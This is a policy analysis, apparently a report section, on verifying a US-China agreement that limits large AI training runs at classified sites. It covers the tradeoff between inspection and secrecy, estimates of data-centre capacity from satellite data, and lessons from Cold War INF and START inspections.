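| Classified site, no filter: exposure rises with the square of access | 33% | 6.4 | Yes |
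| Classified site, no filter: full access really costs 30, not 60 | 33% | 9.8 | Barely |
| Classified site, with filter: the filter also halves what access adds to detection | 65% | 9.8 | Barely |

The gain from cheating is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate for AI. If a short lead could become permanent, the gain might be far above 60. If it exceeded 100, the probability of detection would have to be above 0.50. Even full access provides no more than 0.50 in this example, so no filter would help.

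Exposure may well rise slowly at first. Inspectors would probably start by counting chips and reading power meters, and the most damaging secrets, such as the training code, would be exposed last or not at all. The estimated harm of 60 could also be too high if it came from the organisation whose secrets are at stake. Soviet leaders concluded that their own military had overstated the harm from exposure.

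All these figures assume that inspectors never accuse an honest host. If they did so 5% of the time, and the host then suffered the full penalty of 100, a compliant host would lose 5 on average, before counting any secrets it gave up. Cheating would also become relatively more attractive, because an honest host could still be punished, and deterring it would take about 42% of full access. The host's total loss would then be about 13.5 even at the commercial site, and the deal would fail. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model. They expect a modest rate to make little difference to their results, but accept that a high rate makes deals harder to sustain.

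The example also simplifies Coe and Vaynman's theory by treating the harm from exposure as fixed. In their theory, the danger is that the inspecting state will use what it learns, so revealing the same chip count would be riskier during a crisis over Taiwan than in a calm year.

### How better analysis could narrow the room for agreement

Daley agrees that satellites and automated analysis can reveal more without putting anyone inside a building, but points out that the same analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. New technology may therefore ease the tradeoff less than many people expect. A series of routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring and supply-chain data, even a narrow report on compliance could help a rival work out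 when the next model is due. The host also has to worry about what the rival will learn from stored data in ten years, with better analytical tools.

Daley describes a feedback loop that could follow. The host fears these inferences and provides less data, so the inspecting state becomes less sure that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and worries the host further.

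Better analysis makes violations easier to detect but also increases the damage from leaked data, so whether it prevents a deal depends on which effect is larger. Suppose it raised both detection figures in the worked example by a quarter, to 0.125 from intelligence alone and another 0.50 from full access. The host at the commercial site would then have to allow only 21% of full access, and the deal would survive unless the damage from data leaked under full access more than doubled, from 20 to over 47. That could happen, especially if the host assumes the worst about its rival's abilities. But refusing inspectors wouldn't remove the risk, since the rival could still apply the same analysis to satellite images and job advertisements.

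### Separating the compliance signal from the secret

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which requires that the monitoring system separate the compliance signal from everything else and that the host be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore anything else they see are not enough. Designers would have to say in advance what each device can reveal, then test how much leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data.

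Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measures and reduces leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This suggests that engineers can treat leakage as a quantity to test and reduce, at least in small problems. Daley does not think the work shows that a whole verification regime could withstand a determined state, and calls that possibility conjecture.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a way to audit private material, such as source code, while limiting leakage. An auditor questions an AI system that can see the material, and receives signed results without seeing the material itself. A cap on the number of questions limits leakage to about 80 bits per session. That makes stealing a model this way hopeless, because the weights of a model with 10^12 parameters take up roughly 10^13 bits. But 80 bits could reveal the location of a secret site, since about 49 bits are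 enough to specify any square metre of the Earth's surface. One version also requires trust in the company that runs the AI model, because the company sees some of the data, and China would be very unlikely to let an American company see part of its military's training code.

Still, the tradeoff depends on technique, and the INF negotiators reduced it by using one sensor and a shorter list of sites to visit. Nuclear scientists have since developed devices that measure a warhead and report only whether it passes. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can do the same for AI, so that neither states nor firms have to expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues describe clusters whose security both parties can confirm. The host could load large amounts of secret information into such a cluster, which would output little more than a finding on compliance. MIRI describes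 another design in which devices on a data centre's cables send inspectors only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The inspectors can later ask the operator to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match.

Each design requires militaries to trust equipment instead of inspectors, and a military would have to be sure that its rival had not tampered with the equipment. Coe and Vaynman see the same weakness in a neutral third-party monitor, because one side may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that the other side has infiltrated it.

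Filters of this kind do not help at hidden sites. Better intelligence can ease the tradeoff even at known sites. In the worked example, raising the chance of detection by intelligence alone from 0.10 to 0.20 eased the tradeoff at the classified site slightly more than the filter did.

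## What can be seen from outside

In the worked example, intelligence alone had a 10% chance of catching a forbidden training run. Whether that figure is too low depends on what the inspecting state can observe without the host's permission and on how far a treaty can protect that observation.

### National technical means and the 1972 bargain

National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring. They differ from espionage, in which a state recruits insiders or breaks into networks, usually in breach of the host's law, and from open-source research, which anyone can do with commercial images and public records. In practice, these categories overlap. Wasil and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence, because none of these needs the host's consent. The narrower meaning matters legally because arms control treaties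 protect national technical means but not spies.

*Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the US-Soviet treaties that rely on national technical means never define them. The omission was deliberate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CIA director Richard Helms explained in 1971 that leaving the term vague protected American methods and avoided offending the Soviet Union. A list could also have left any system missing from it unprotected. But the vagueness allowed a party to refuse to recognise a method it disliked and then obstruct it. For example, the Soviet Union never accepted American listening stations in third countries.

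The legal protection dates from the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check compliance by national technical means, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive missiles, which came out of the same talks (SALT I), contains the same commitments. The US Department of State (1972) explained that the commitment not to interfere would protect a verification satellite in orbit. In 1960 the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. It had also objected to satellites, but SIPRI recounts that it dropped the objection in 1963 without explaining why.

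The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices. On the same terms, the example agreement would forbid China to dazzle an American satellite with a laser or disguise new cooling equipment. But *Methodology*, which explains how the non-profit institute Epoch AI maps data centres, notes that Chinese electrical substations are often inside buildings, and China could keep building them that way. Neither prohibition would require a state to declassify anything, and the missile silos that satellites counted in the 1970s were also secret military sites.

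The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where one side could ask about something its satellites had detected and the other could volunteer an explanation. A similar body for AI would let a host answer questions about a classified site without letting anyone in, though the state asking would still have to decide whether to believe the answers.

The interception of signals is harder for treaties to protect than satellite photography. SIPRI says that states don't generally accept the interception of their communications as a legitimate national technical means, with a narrow exception for telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, allowed encryption of telemetry unless it impeded verification. When the United States complained about Soviet encryption, the Soviet Union reportedly asked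 which data the Americans needed. The United States was reluctant to answer because doing so would have revealed what it could intercept. The problem would be worse for AI, since data centres encrypt their traffic for ordinary commercial reasons.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked at how common these protections are, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All 10 clauses against interference and all 7 bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. Multilateral treaties can include them too. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe has both, and *Article IV*, a US analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, describes a multilateral clause against interference that leaves states free to protect sensitive installations. The pattern is still encouraging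 for the example agreement, whose two parties have large satellite fleets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect states to keep some AI monitoring under national control, including monitoring of power and chips.

### What each source shows

Satellite images are good for confirming that a large data centre exists and tracking its construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested this on two sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. At the AI company xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines where permits allowed 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after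 public complaints. Comparing the permitted number with a count from the air is close to how imagery is used in arms control.

Images reveal much less once a site is running. Cars outside suggest that staff are present, but the roof hides the chips. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find a data centre from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading in the news that they were there, and it already knew what Amazon's buildings looked like. A state hiding a classified site would try to prevent such news reports and could choose an unfamiliar design.

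Heat could show whether a site is in use, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume ends up as heat. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be enough to pick out useful features of buildings. Wasil and colleagues note that a host could try to hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water.

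Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its power supply. In Memphis, the local utility had published one substation's planned capacity of 150 megawatts (MW). A new substation of about the same size suggested another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. In a less open country, the inspecting state might have to use espionage to get data from the grid operator. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could roughly estimate the number of computing operations from a site's energy use, but that this might detect only large violations. A host could put its cluster inside a power plant, where high energy use attracts less attention.

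Analysts can use chip sales and customs records to estimate roughly how many chips a country could be hiding, by comparing the number it has acquired with the number they can locate. A surge in imports beyond what its declared data centres need would be a warning. These records are most useful for countries that import their chips, and China increasingly makes its own.

A large cluster is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power the computing equipment itself uses), so a 450 MW cluster would cost about $17 billion. Banks could flag purchases on that scale, although shell companies can disguise them. A government could also pay from a secret budget. The US intelligence budget is over $100 billion a year, and only the total is public.

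None of these sources is likely to reveal what a cluster is for. An employee or intercepted messages between engineers might. Wasil and colleagues propose attracting whistleblowers with anonymous channels, legal support and money. The US securities regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. But money may not persuade someone who faces prison for talking to a foreign government. Regular interviews with staff might help, but they need the host's cooperation. Evidence from a spy or an intercept is awkward to use because a public accusation can expose its source.

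### Estimating a data centre's capacity

Epoch AI has published a method for estimating a data centre's IT power from features visible from outside. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and fans and use a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Dividing this figure by an allowance for heat from other sources gives the IT power.

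To estimate the number of chips, the analysts first infer the likely type from what the site's owner had bought about three months earlier. They then divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. For many systems, this is about 1.74 times the chip's rated power. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives the most computing the site could do.

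Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure, but most sites have no such confirmation. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, though Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 450 MW, that means a range of about 320 to 630 MW.

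Misidentifying the equipment can cause bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Sites below 100 MW often go unnoticed, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. In November 2025 the database covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the institute concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States.

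An intelligence agency has sharper images and more sources than a non-profit, so it should do better than this. But classification would make one step of the method harder for anyone. The cooling equipment would still be visible, while the type of chip would be uncertain if nobody outside knew who owned the site or what they had bought. (Whether a state project would also remove other commercial clues is a separate matter.)

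### How visible is a large training run?

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^27 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier (10^15 operations per second and 40%), one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations over the period, so the run needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 450 megawatts, and a single site using that much power would be hard to hide.

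The power figure is realistic for the Nvidia H100, which is rated at 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with the allowance for servers and about 1.5 with cooling. Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, also comes to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. But the speed figure is too low. An H100 reaches 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and make the chip about twice as fast. Nvidia's later GB200 chips reach roughly 5 × 10^15 and use about 2.5 kilowatts each, including all overheads.

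The size of the run is ambitious but plausible. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs would reach 10^27 operations in late 2027. The hardware already exists. 404 Media quotes an estimate that 110,000 GB200 chips were working at xAI's Colossus 2 site in late 2025. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10^27 operations in about 53 days.

The newer chips make the same run much less conspicuous, as do a longer schedule and a division of the work among several sites.

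| Training run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations in 90 days, original assumptions | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| The same chips, using 8-bit numbers | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| GB200-generation chips | 64,000 | 160 MW |
| GB200-generation chips, over 180 days | 32,000 | 80 MW |
| GB200-generation chips, ten sites, 90 days | 6,400 | 16 MW |
| 10^26 operations on GB200-generation chips, one site, 90 days | 6,400 | 16 MW |

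If a run is divided among ten sites, they have to exchange results over long distances, so the chips may spend more time waiting. But even if this halved their efficiency, each site would need only about 32 MW, far below the size at which Epoch AI starts to miss data centres.

More efficient chips shrink the cluster a run needs, which hides the run even though it still violates the agreement. Better algorithms also shrink the cluster, but they reduce the run's size as the agreement measures it, so the run may fall below the threshold and be legal without a declaration.

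The last row of the table is the most troubling for the example agreement. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, a forbidden run needs only a medium-sized data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in less than five months, and 100,000 would reach it in about 15 days.

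SIPRI's more reassuring rule of thumb was that the greater a violation's military significance, the less likely it is to stay secret. It dismissed a scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking buildings, because cheating on that scale would take years and involve many people. The rule probably applies to building a secret 450 MW site, but it applies less well to a forbidden run on chips a state already has for lawful work, which a fairly small team could finish in weeks.

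### Does classification leave only intelligence?

These findings bear on an argument that classifying frontier AI would make an agreement impossible to verify properly:

1. Classified sites admit no foreign inspectors.
2. Without inspectors, only outside observation remains.
3. Outside observation cannot show what a cluster computes.

If all this is true, the inspecting state would have to rely on intelligence that doesn't show whether a cluster is being put to a permitted or a forbidden use. The claim about inspectors depends on how states have treated secret military sites, and the claim that only outside observation remains leaves out devices that could send data from inside a data centre. Imagery, power data and the other sources can test only the claim about what outsiders can see.

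Outside observation can often establish where a large site is, when it was ready, roughly how much power it can use and perhaps whether it is running. Like a chip count, this gives a ceiling on the site's computing, and a site whose ceiling is below the agreement's threshold can't have broken the agreement alone. The usefulness of outside observation depends heavily on the threshold the parties choose. Assuming GB200-generation chips running at full efficiency for 90 days, a threshold of 10^26 operations would clear only sites smaller than about 6 MW, while a threshold of 10^28 would clear any site smaller than about 640 MW.

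Outsiders mostly can't tell what a larger site is being used for. A 450 MW cluster that answers customers' questions looks much like one that is training a model. Even in the United States, with its permits and company announcements, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be of little use from outside, because it relies on measurements of the hardware. An outsider measuring a whole site's power use would see many jobs mixed together, and the operator could use batteries to smooth the load. Detailed grid data might still reveal a very large training run if the operator took no precautions.

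The claim that outside observation can't reveal the workload, the model or its purpose is close to true for national technical means and open-source research alone. It is false if outside observation includes spies and intercepted messages, which can reveal all three. But a state can't count on having a source in the right building, and a treaty is unlikely to protect one.

The negotiators of 1972 dealt with a similar difficulty by limiting things that satellites could count. An AI agreement could do the same by requiring states to declare every data centre above, say, 100 MW, or by capping the total power of such sites. States could do much of the checking by satellite even if every site were classified. But that agreement would cover many data centres that never train a frontier model, and would miss training runs divided among smaller sites. Unlike the example agreement, it would also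 give no advance notice of training runs.

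## How inspection entered secret military programmes in the Cold War

Classified sites do sometimes admit foreign inspectors, even in the Soviet Union, where this would have seemed out of the question in 1985. Three years later, American inspectors moved into a closed Soviet city to watch the gate of a missile factory. Apart from a gap of about 16 months, American teams went on inspecting Soviet and then Russian nuclear forces until 2020. The usefulness of this precedent for an AI agreement depends on why Soviet leaders changed their minds, how much the inspectors could see, and why they had to leave.

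### Decades of refusal

The Soviet Union refused inspection for decades because it feared that the United States would use inspectors as spies, according to The American Conservative. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, Khrushchev dismissed this as espionage. But Moscow accepted inspectors where it had nothing to hide. Woolf notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 permitted on-site inspections, on a continent where no state was supposed to have military forces.

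In the 1963 test-ban talks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, so both sides were at least willing to discuss visits to their own territory. Daley points out that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five would not have been enough. American opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology and on whether anyone noticed the digging. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Still, Khrushchev's offer shows that a Soviet leader was prepared to trade a little secrecy for an agreement long before Gorbachev.

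The missile agreements of the 1970s did not use inspectors. Under SALT I, each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, and the treaties prohibited interference with those satellites. SALT II would have added a simple exchange of weapon numbers and required some weapons under different limits to look different from outside, so that satellites could tell them apart.

This approach worked less well for missiles that moved. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, which had three warheads, a range of 5,000 kilometres and a mobile launcher. Such missiles were hard to count by satellite, because satellites could not observe a factory continuously or show which vehicles leaving it carried a missile. The Pentagon was already considering inspection as a possible solution. Its Defense Nuclear Agency funded a study by Baker, Hart and Doherty under a 1983 contract, *An Assessment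 of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*.

### The first inspectors

The Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement among 35 states about military exercises in Europe, was the first to let foreign inspectors check military activity on Soviet soil. A state that doubted what another was doing could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request. They watched troops in the field, but the host could keep them out of military installations and other restricted places. An American team carried out an inspection under the agreement near Minsk in August 1987.

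The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, let inspectors into missile bases. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction and returned at short notice to make sure no missiles had come back. In July and August 1988 the two sides carried out more than 150 inspections to confirm the initial declarations.

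According to International Information Programs, the parties had listed 133 sites in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. Inspectors could visit only these sites. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a classified US history written for the Senate, recounts that Soviet negotiators first expected inspectors to count only the missiles their hosts showed them. But the final rules let inspectors look into any structure or container at a listed site that was large enough to hide a banned missile, stage or launcher.

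In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the American test site in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in September. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The United States preferred a method that used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. A cable so close to a weapon might also pick up signals about its design, so the rules agreed in 1990 let the host block those signals. The 1974 treaty took effect that December.

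### Washington's retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In March 1987 the United States proposed much more inspection than it eventually accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* called the package probably the most sweeping ever submitted in arms negotiations. Each side would have been able to visit suspect sites and permanently station officials in the other's country. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, argued that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union, because American society was already more open. But the article also quoted Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, who asked whether the benefits of a continuous Soviet presence would outweigh the risk of espionage.

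Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for "challenge" inspections, and Washington then had to consider Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Some hard-liners had apparently supported it because they hoped the Soviets would reject it. In late August the United States eased its demands and sought to limit the inspections to a few facilities.

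The official explanation was that the treaty had changed. Earlier drafts would have let each side keep missiles carrying 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. In July Gorbachev accepted a total ban, which would leave no permitted missiles or active launch sites to serve as cover for banned ones. The ban made verification easier, but it could not reveal a missile in an unlisted warehouse. The CIA acknowledged in its *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missiles.

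The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledges another reason the United States chose inspections short of "anywhere, anytime". Every inspection right would be reciprocal, so the government weighed the benefit of visiting suspect sites against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. It decided that more limited inspections served American interests better, in effect accepting a higher risk of missing a hidden Soviet missile to protect its own secrets.

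The same reciprocity would apply to the example agreement. If American negotiators demanded access to any Chinese building that might hold a large cluster, China could demand access to the computing centres of the National Security Agency. The two sides would probably settle on a list of sites, which would help inspectors verify declared runs but would be much less useful for finding undeclared ones.

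### At the factory gate

Washington had given up inspecting suspect sites, but a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles still posed a problem. The Soviet Union wanted to keep producing the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty did not cover, at the plant in Votkinsk where it had assembled the banned SS-20. In October 1987 it told the Americans that the first stages of the two missiles looked alike. It then revived an American proposal, which Washington no longer considered essential, to station inspectors permanently at the factory gate. In return, Soviet inspectors could watch a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

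Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they watched the exits day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, American inspectors could measure, weigh and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so an X-ray image of the canister could show which missile it held. The Americans could also have a canister opened for inspection eight times a year. They learned how many missiles left the plant and that none was an SS-20, while the guidance systems, warheads and production methods stayed secret.

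The United States did part of its checking by satellite at the bases where the SS-25s were deployed. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviet Union to open the sliding roofs of the missile garages and bring the missiles out to show that none was an SS-20.

Magna was a working private factory, and between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the 185-acre site each week. Before the Soviet inspectors arrived, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the company and the government put a two-mile double fence around the site and built a single exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage. All employees had security training. American escorts accompanied the inspectors everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", in the words of the general in charge.

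The treaty also had to cover missiles based in other countries. The United States made a separate agreement with the five NATO allies that hosted its missiles, and the Soviet Union exchanged diplomatic notes with each of them to gain access to the bases. If American or Chinese companies train models in data centres abroad, the example agreement would need similar arrangements.

### Long-range missiles

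The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991, extended inspection to the long-range weapons that both regarded as the core of their security. Woolf counts 12 types of inspection, and short-notice visits under an annual quota were the most important for catching violations. To track mobile missiles, each side gave every one a serial number and announced when it moved between sites. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk and counted new missiles leaving the plant. An inspector who found a missile with the wrong number at a base would have had evidence of a violation.

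START inspectors could also check that a missile carried no more warheads than its declared maximum. New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, let inspectors count the actual number on each missile they inspected. The host could still put a cover on each warhead to hide its shape.

| Inspections | How many | Notice | What inspectors could check | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Up to 3 a year in each state | Entry within 36 hours of the request | Exercises and troops in the field | Military installations and restricted areas |
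| INF Treaty, short-notice visits, 1988–2001 | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 | 16 hours before arrival in the country, then at most 9 hours to reach the chosen site | Anything on a listed site that could hold a banned item | Unlisted sites |
| INF Treaty, factory gates | Up to 30 resident inspectors on each side | None, because monitoring was continuous | Large vehicles leaving the plant, and 8 opened canisters a year | The inside of the plant |
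| START, quota visits, 1995–2009 | 28 a year | 16 hours before arrival | Numbers and types of missiles, and the maximum number of warheads | The electronics and structure of a missile's front end |
| New START, quota visits, 2011–2020 | 18 a year | 32 hours before arrival | Serial numbers, and the actual number of warheads on a chosen missile | The warheads under their covers |

Woolf emphasises that the START inspections were not an independent source of information. Satellites and data exchanges supplied the weapons totals, and the inspections made it riskier to lie about them. Former participants also said they learned useful things about weapons and procedures that were unrelated to the treaty's limits. That built trust in the 1990s, but militaries also worry about this kind of exposure.

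The treaties had a good record while inspections continued. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the INF, START or New START verification systems. This is encouraging, though the record can't include violations that went undetected.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

Gorbachev's policy is the best explanation of the timing. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the INF talks in 1983, and within four years Soviet leaders were offering verification that went beyond the American position. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the Politburo decided in February 1987 to separate the INF talks from the disputes over long-range missiles and missile defence. A memorandum sent to Gorbachev the day before argued that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Gorbachev offered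 Secretary of State George Shultz extensive verification in April.

American officials gave a different explanation. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited American persistence and NATO unity, but it was writing for senators who were about to vote on the treaty. Its account is more useful on the details of inspection. According to the agency, Soviet negotiators resisted short notice, for example, and wanted time to prepare a site before inspectors came, so Gorbachev seems to have accepted inspection in principle before his officials accepted what it involved.

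The United States wanted inspectors because satellites struggled to count mobile missiles such as the SS-20. This does not explain why the Soviet Union let inspectors in, since the problem had existed for a decade before Moscow agreed to inspections. The form of inspection reflected the need to tell similar weapons apart. Resident inspectors went to Votkinsk because satellites could not distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 inside a canister.

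Both sides also had to want the limits. The National Security Archive says the Soviet military supported the INF Treaty because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, though many officers objected to giving up shorter-range missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty hugely unequal but say Moscow still saw it as serving the national interest. Shared interest cannot fully explain the inspections either, because both sides had also wanted limits in 1972 and had agreed to them without inspectors.

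All three conditions were probably necessary, though one case cannot prove it. Inspection clearly did not depend on Gorbachev once it had started, since it continued under Yeltsin and for many years under Putin.

### The inspectors leave

INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. The missile ban remained, but each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check it. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States gave Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia denied any violation, and the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. American intelligence had found the missile but could not settle the dispute. Inspectors might not have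 settled it either, since they had the right to inspect only listed sites.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused. Bugos (2022), in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, reported that Washington would not negotiate a new arrangement until inspections resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. By then it was at war in Ukraine, and the United States was arming Ukraine. Classification had not kept inspectors out of Russia's missile bases before, and the bases had not become more secret since, so the change in political relations explains the end of inspections better than secrecy does.

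New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the United States never replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and US officials said they wanted China to take part in talks. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) said that there were no active negotiations, while the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking. Straight Arrow News quotes the analyst Nikolai Sokov as saying that even an informal promise to respect the old limits would not bring inspectors back.

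Without the treaty, the United States must rely mainly on satellites and other national technical means. Before the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposed "cooperative technical means" to verify limits without on-site visits. In an early example of such cooperation, the Soviet Union opened garage roofs for American satellites. A host that will not admit foreigners to a classified data centre might agree to something similar, such as leaving its cooling equipment uncovered, which would help outsiders estimate the size of the cluster.

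### How far the example carries over to AI

For about 30 years, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, allowed inspections at some of the most secret military sites in the world without declassifying their missile designs. They agreed on a few facts that inspectors could check, mostly numbers, lengths and locations, and kept the rest secret. A state that classifies its frontier AI could in principle do the same.

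Chips are the part of frontier AI that most resembles missiles. Inspectors could record their serial numbers as they leave the factory and later check a sample at declared data centres, much as START inspectors did with mobile missiles. Before START, American officials worried that they did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had already built. Inspectors would face the same problem with AI chips, because millions are already in use. The uncertainty about missiles shrank over 15 years of inspections, partly because any hidden ones would have been ageing without proper maintenance. Hidden chips would become outdated even faster, but they could do a lot of forbidden training first.

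Checking what leaves through a factory gate works less well for chips than for missiles. The inspectors at Magna could ignore any vehicle too small for a rocket stage, but one person can carry several AI chips in a bag. A trained model could be sent out over a cable, though the example agreement does not restrict finished models. Better algorithms are a further difficulty, because inspectors would need to know what researchers are working on, which missile inspectors never had to find out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on research as well as on chips, and would check them with interviews and whistleblowers.

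Training runs are also much shorter than the life of a missile. Under New START, the United States could make 18 visits a year to about 34 Russian sites. If it had chosen sites at random, it would have had about a 42% chance of visiting any particular site within a year, and more than a 99% chance within ten years. Russia would therefore have run a lasting risk by hiding a missile at a listed base. At the same rate, inspectors would have only about a 4% chance of visiting a particular site during a 30-day training run. They could choose sites better than at random, but they might learn of the run from records only after it had finished.

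The resident inspectors at Votkinsk are a better model for AI than the occasional visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly propose continuous monitoring of computing as the main check, with inspections when something looks wrong. At a classified data centre, however, the equivalent of inspectors at the factory gate would be a device that monitors what the chips are doing. A military might find that much more intrusive than foreigners measuring railcars outside the fence.

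Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy would be manageable for AI if engineers develop inspection methods that protect private data. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. On this view, the United States and China could begin with a few commercial data centres and add classified ones later. But it took more than 20 years to get from the INF Treaty to New START, and there may not be that much time for AI.

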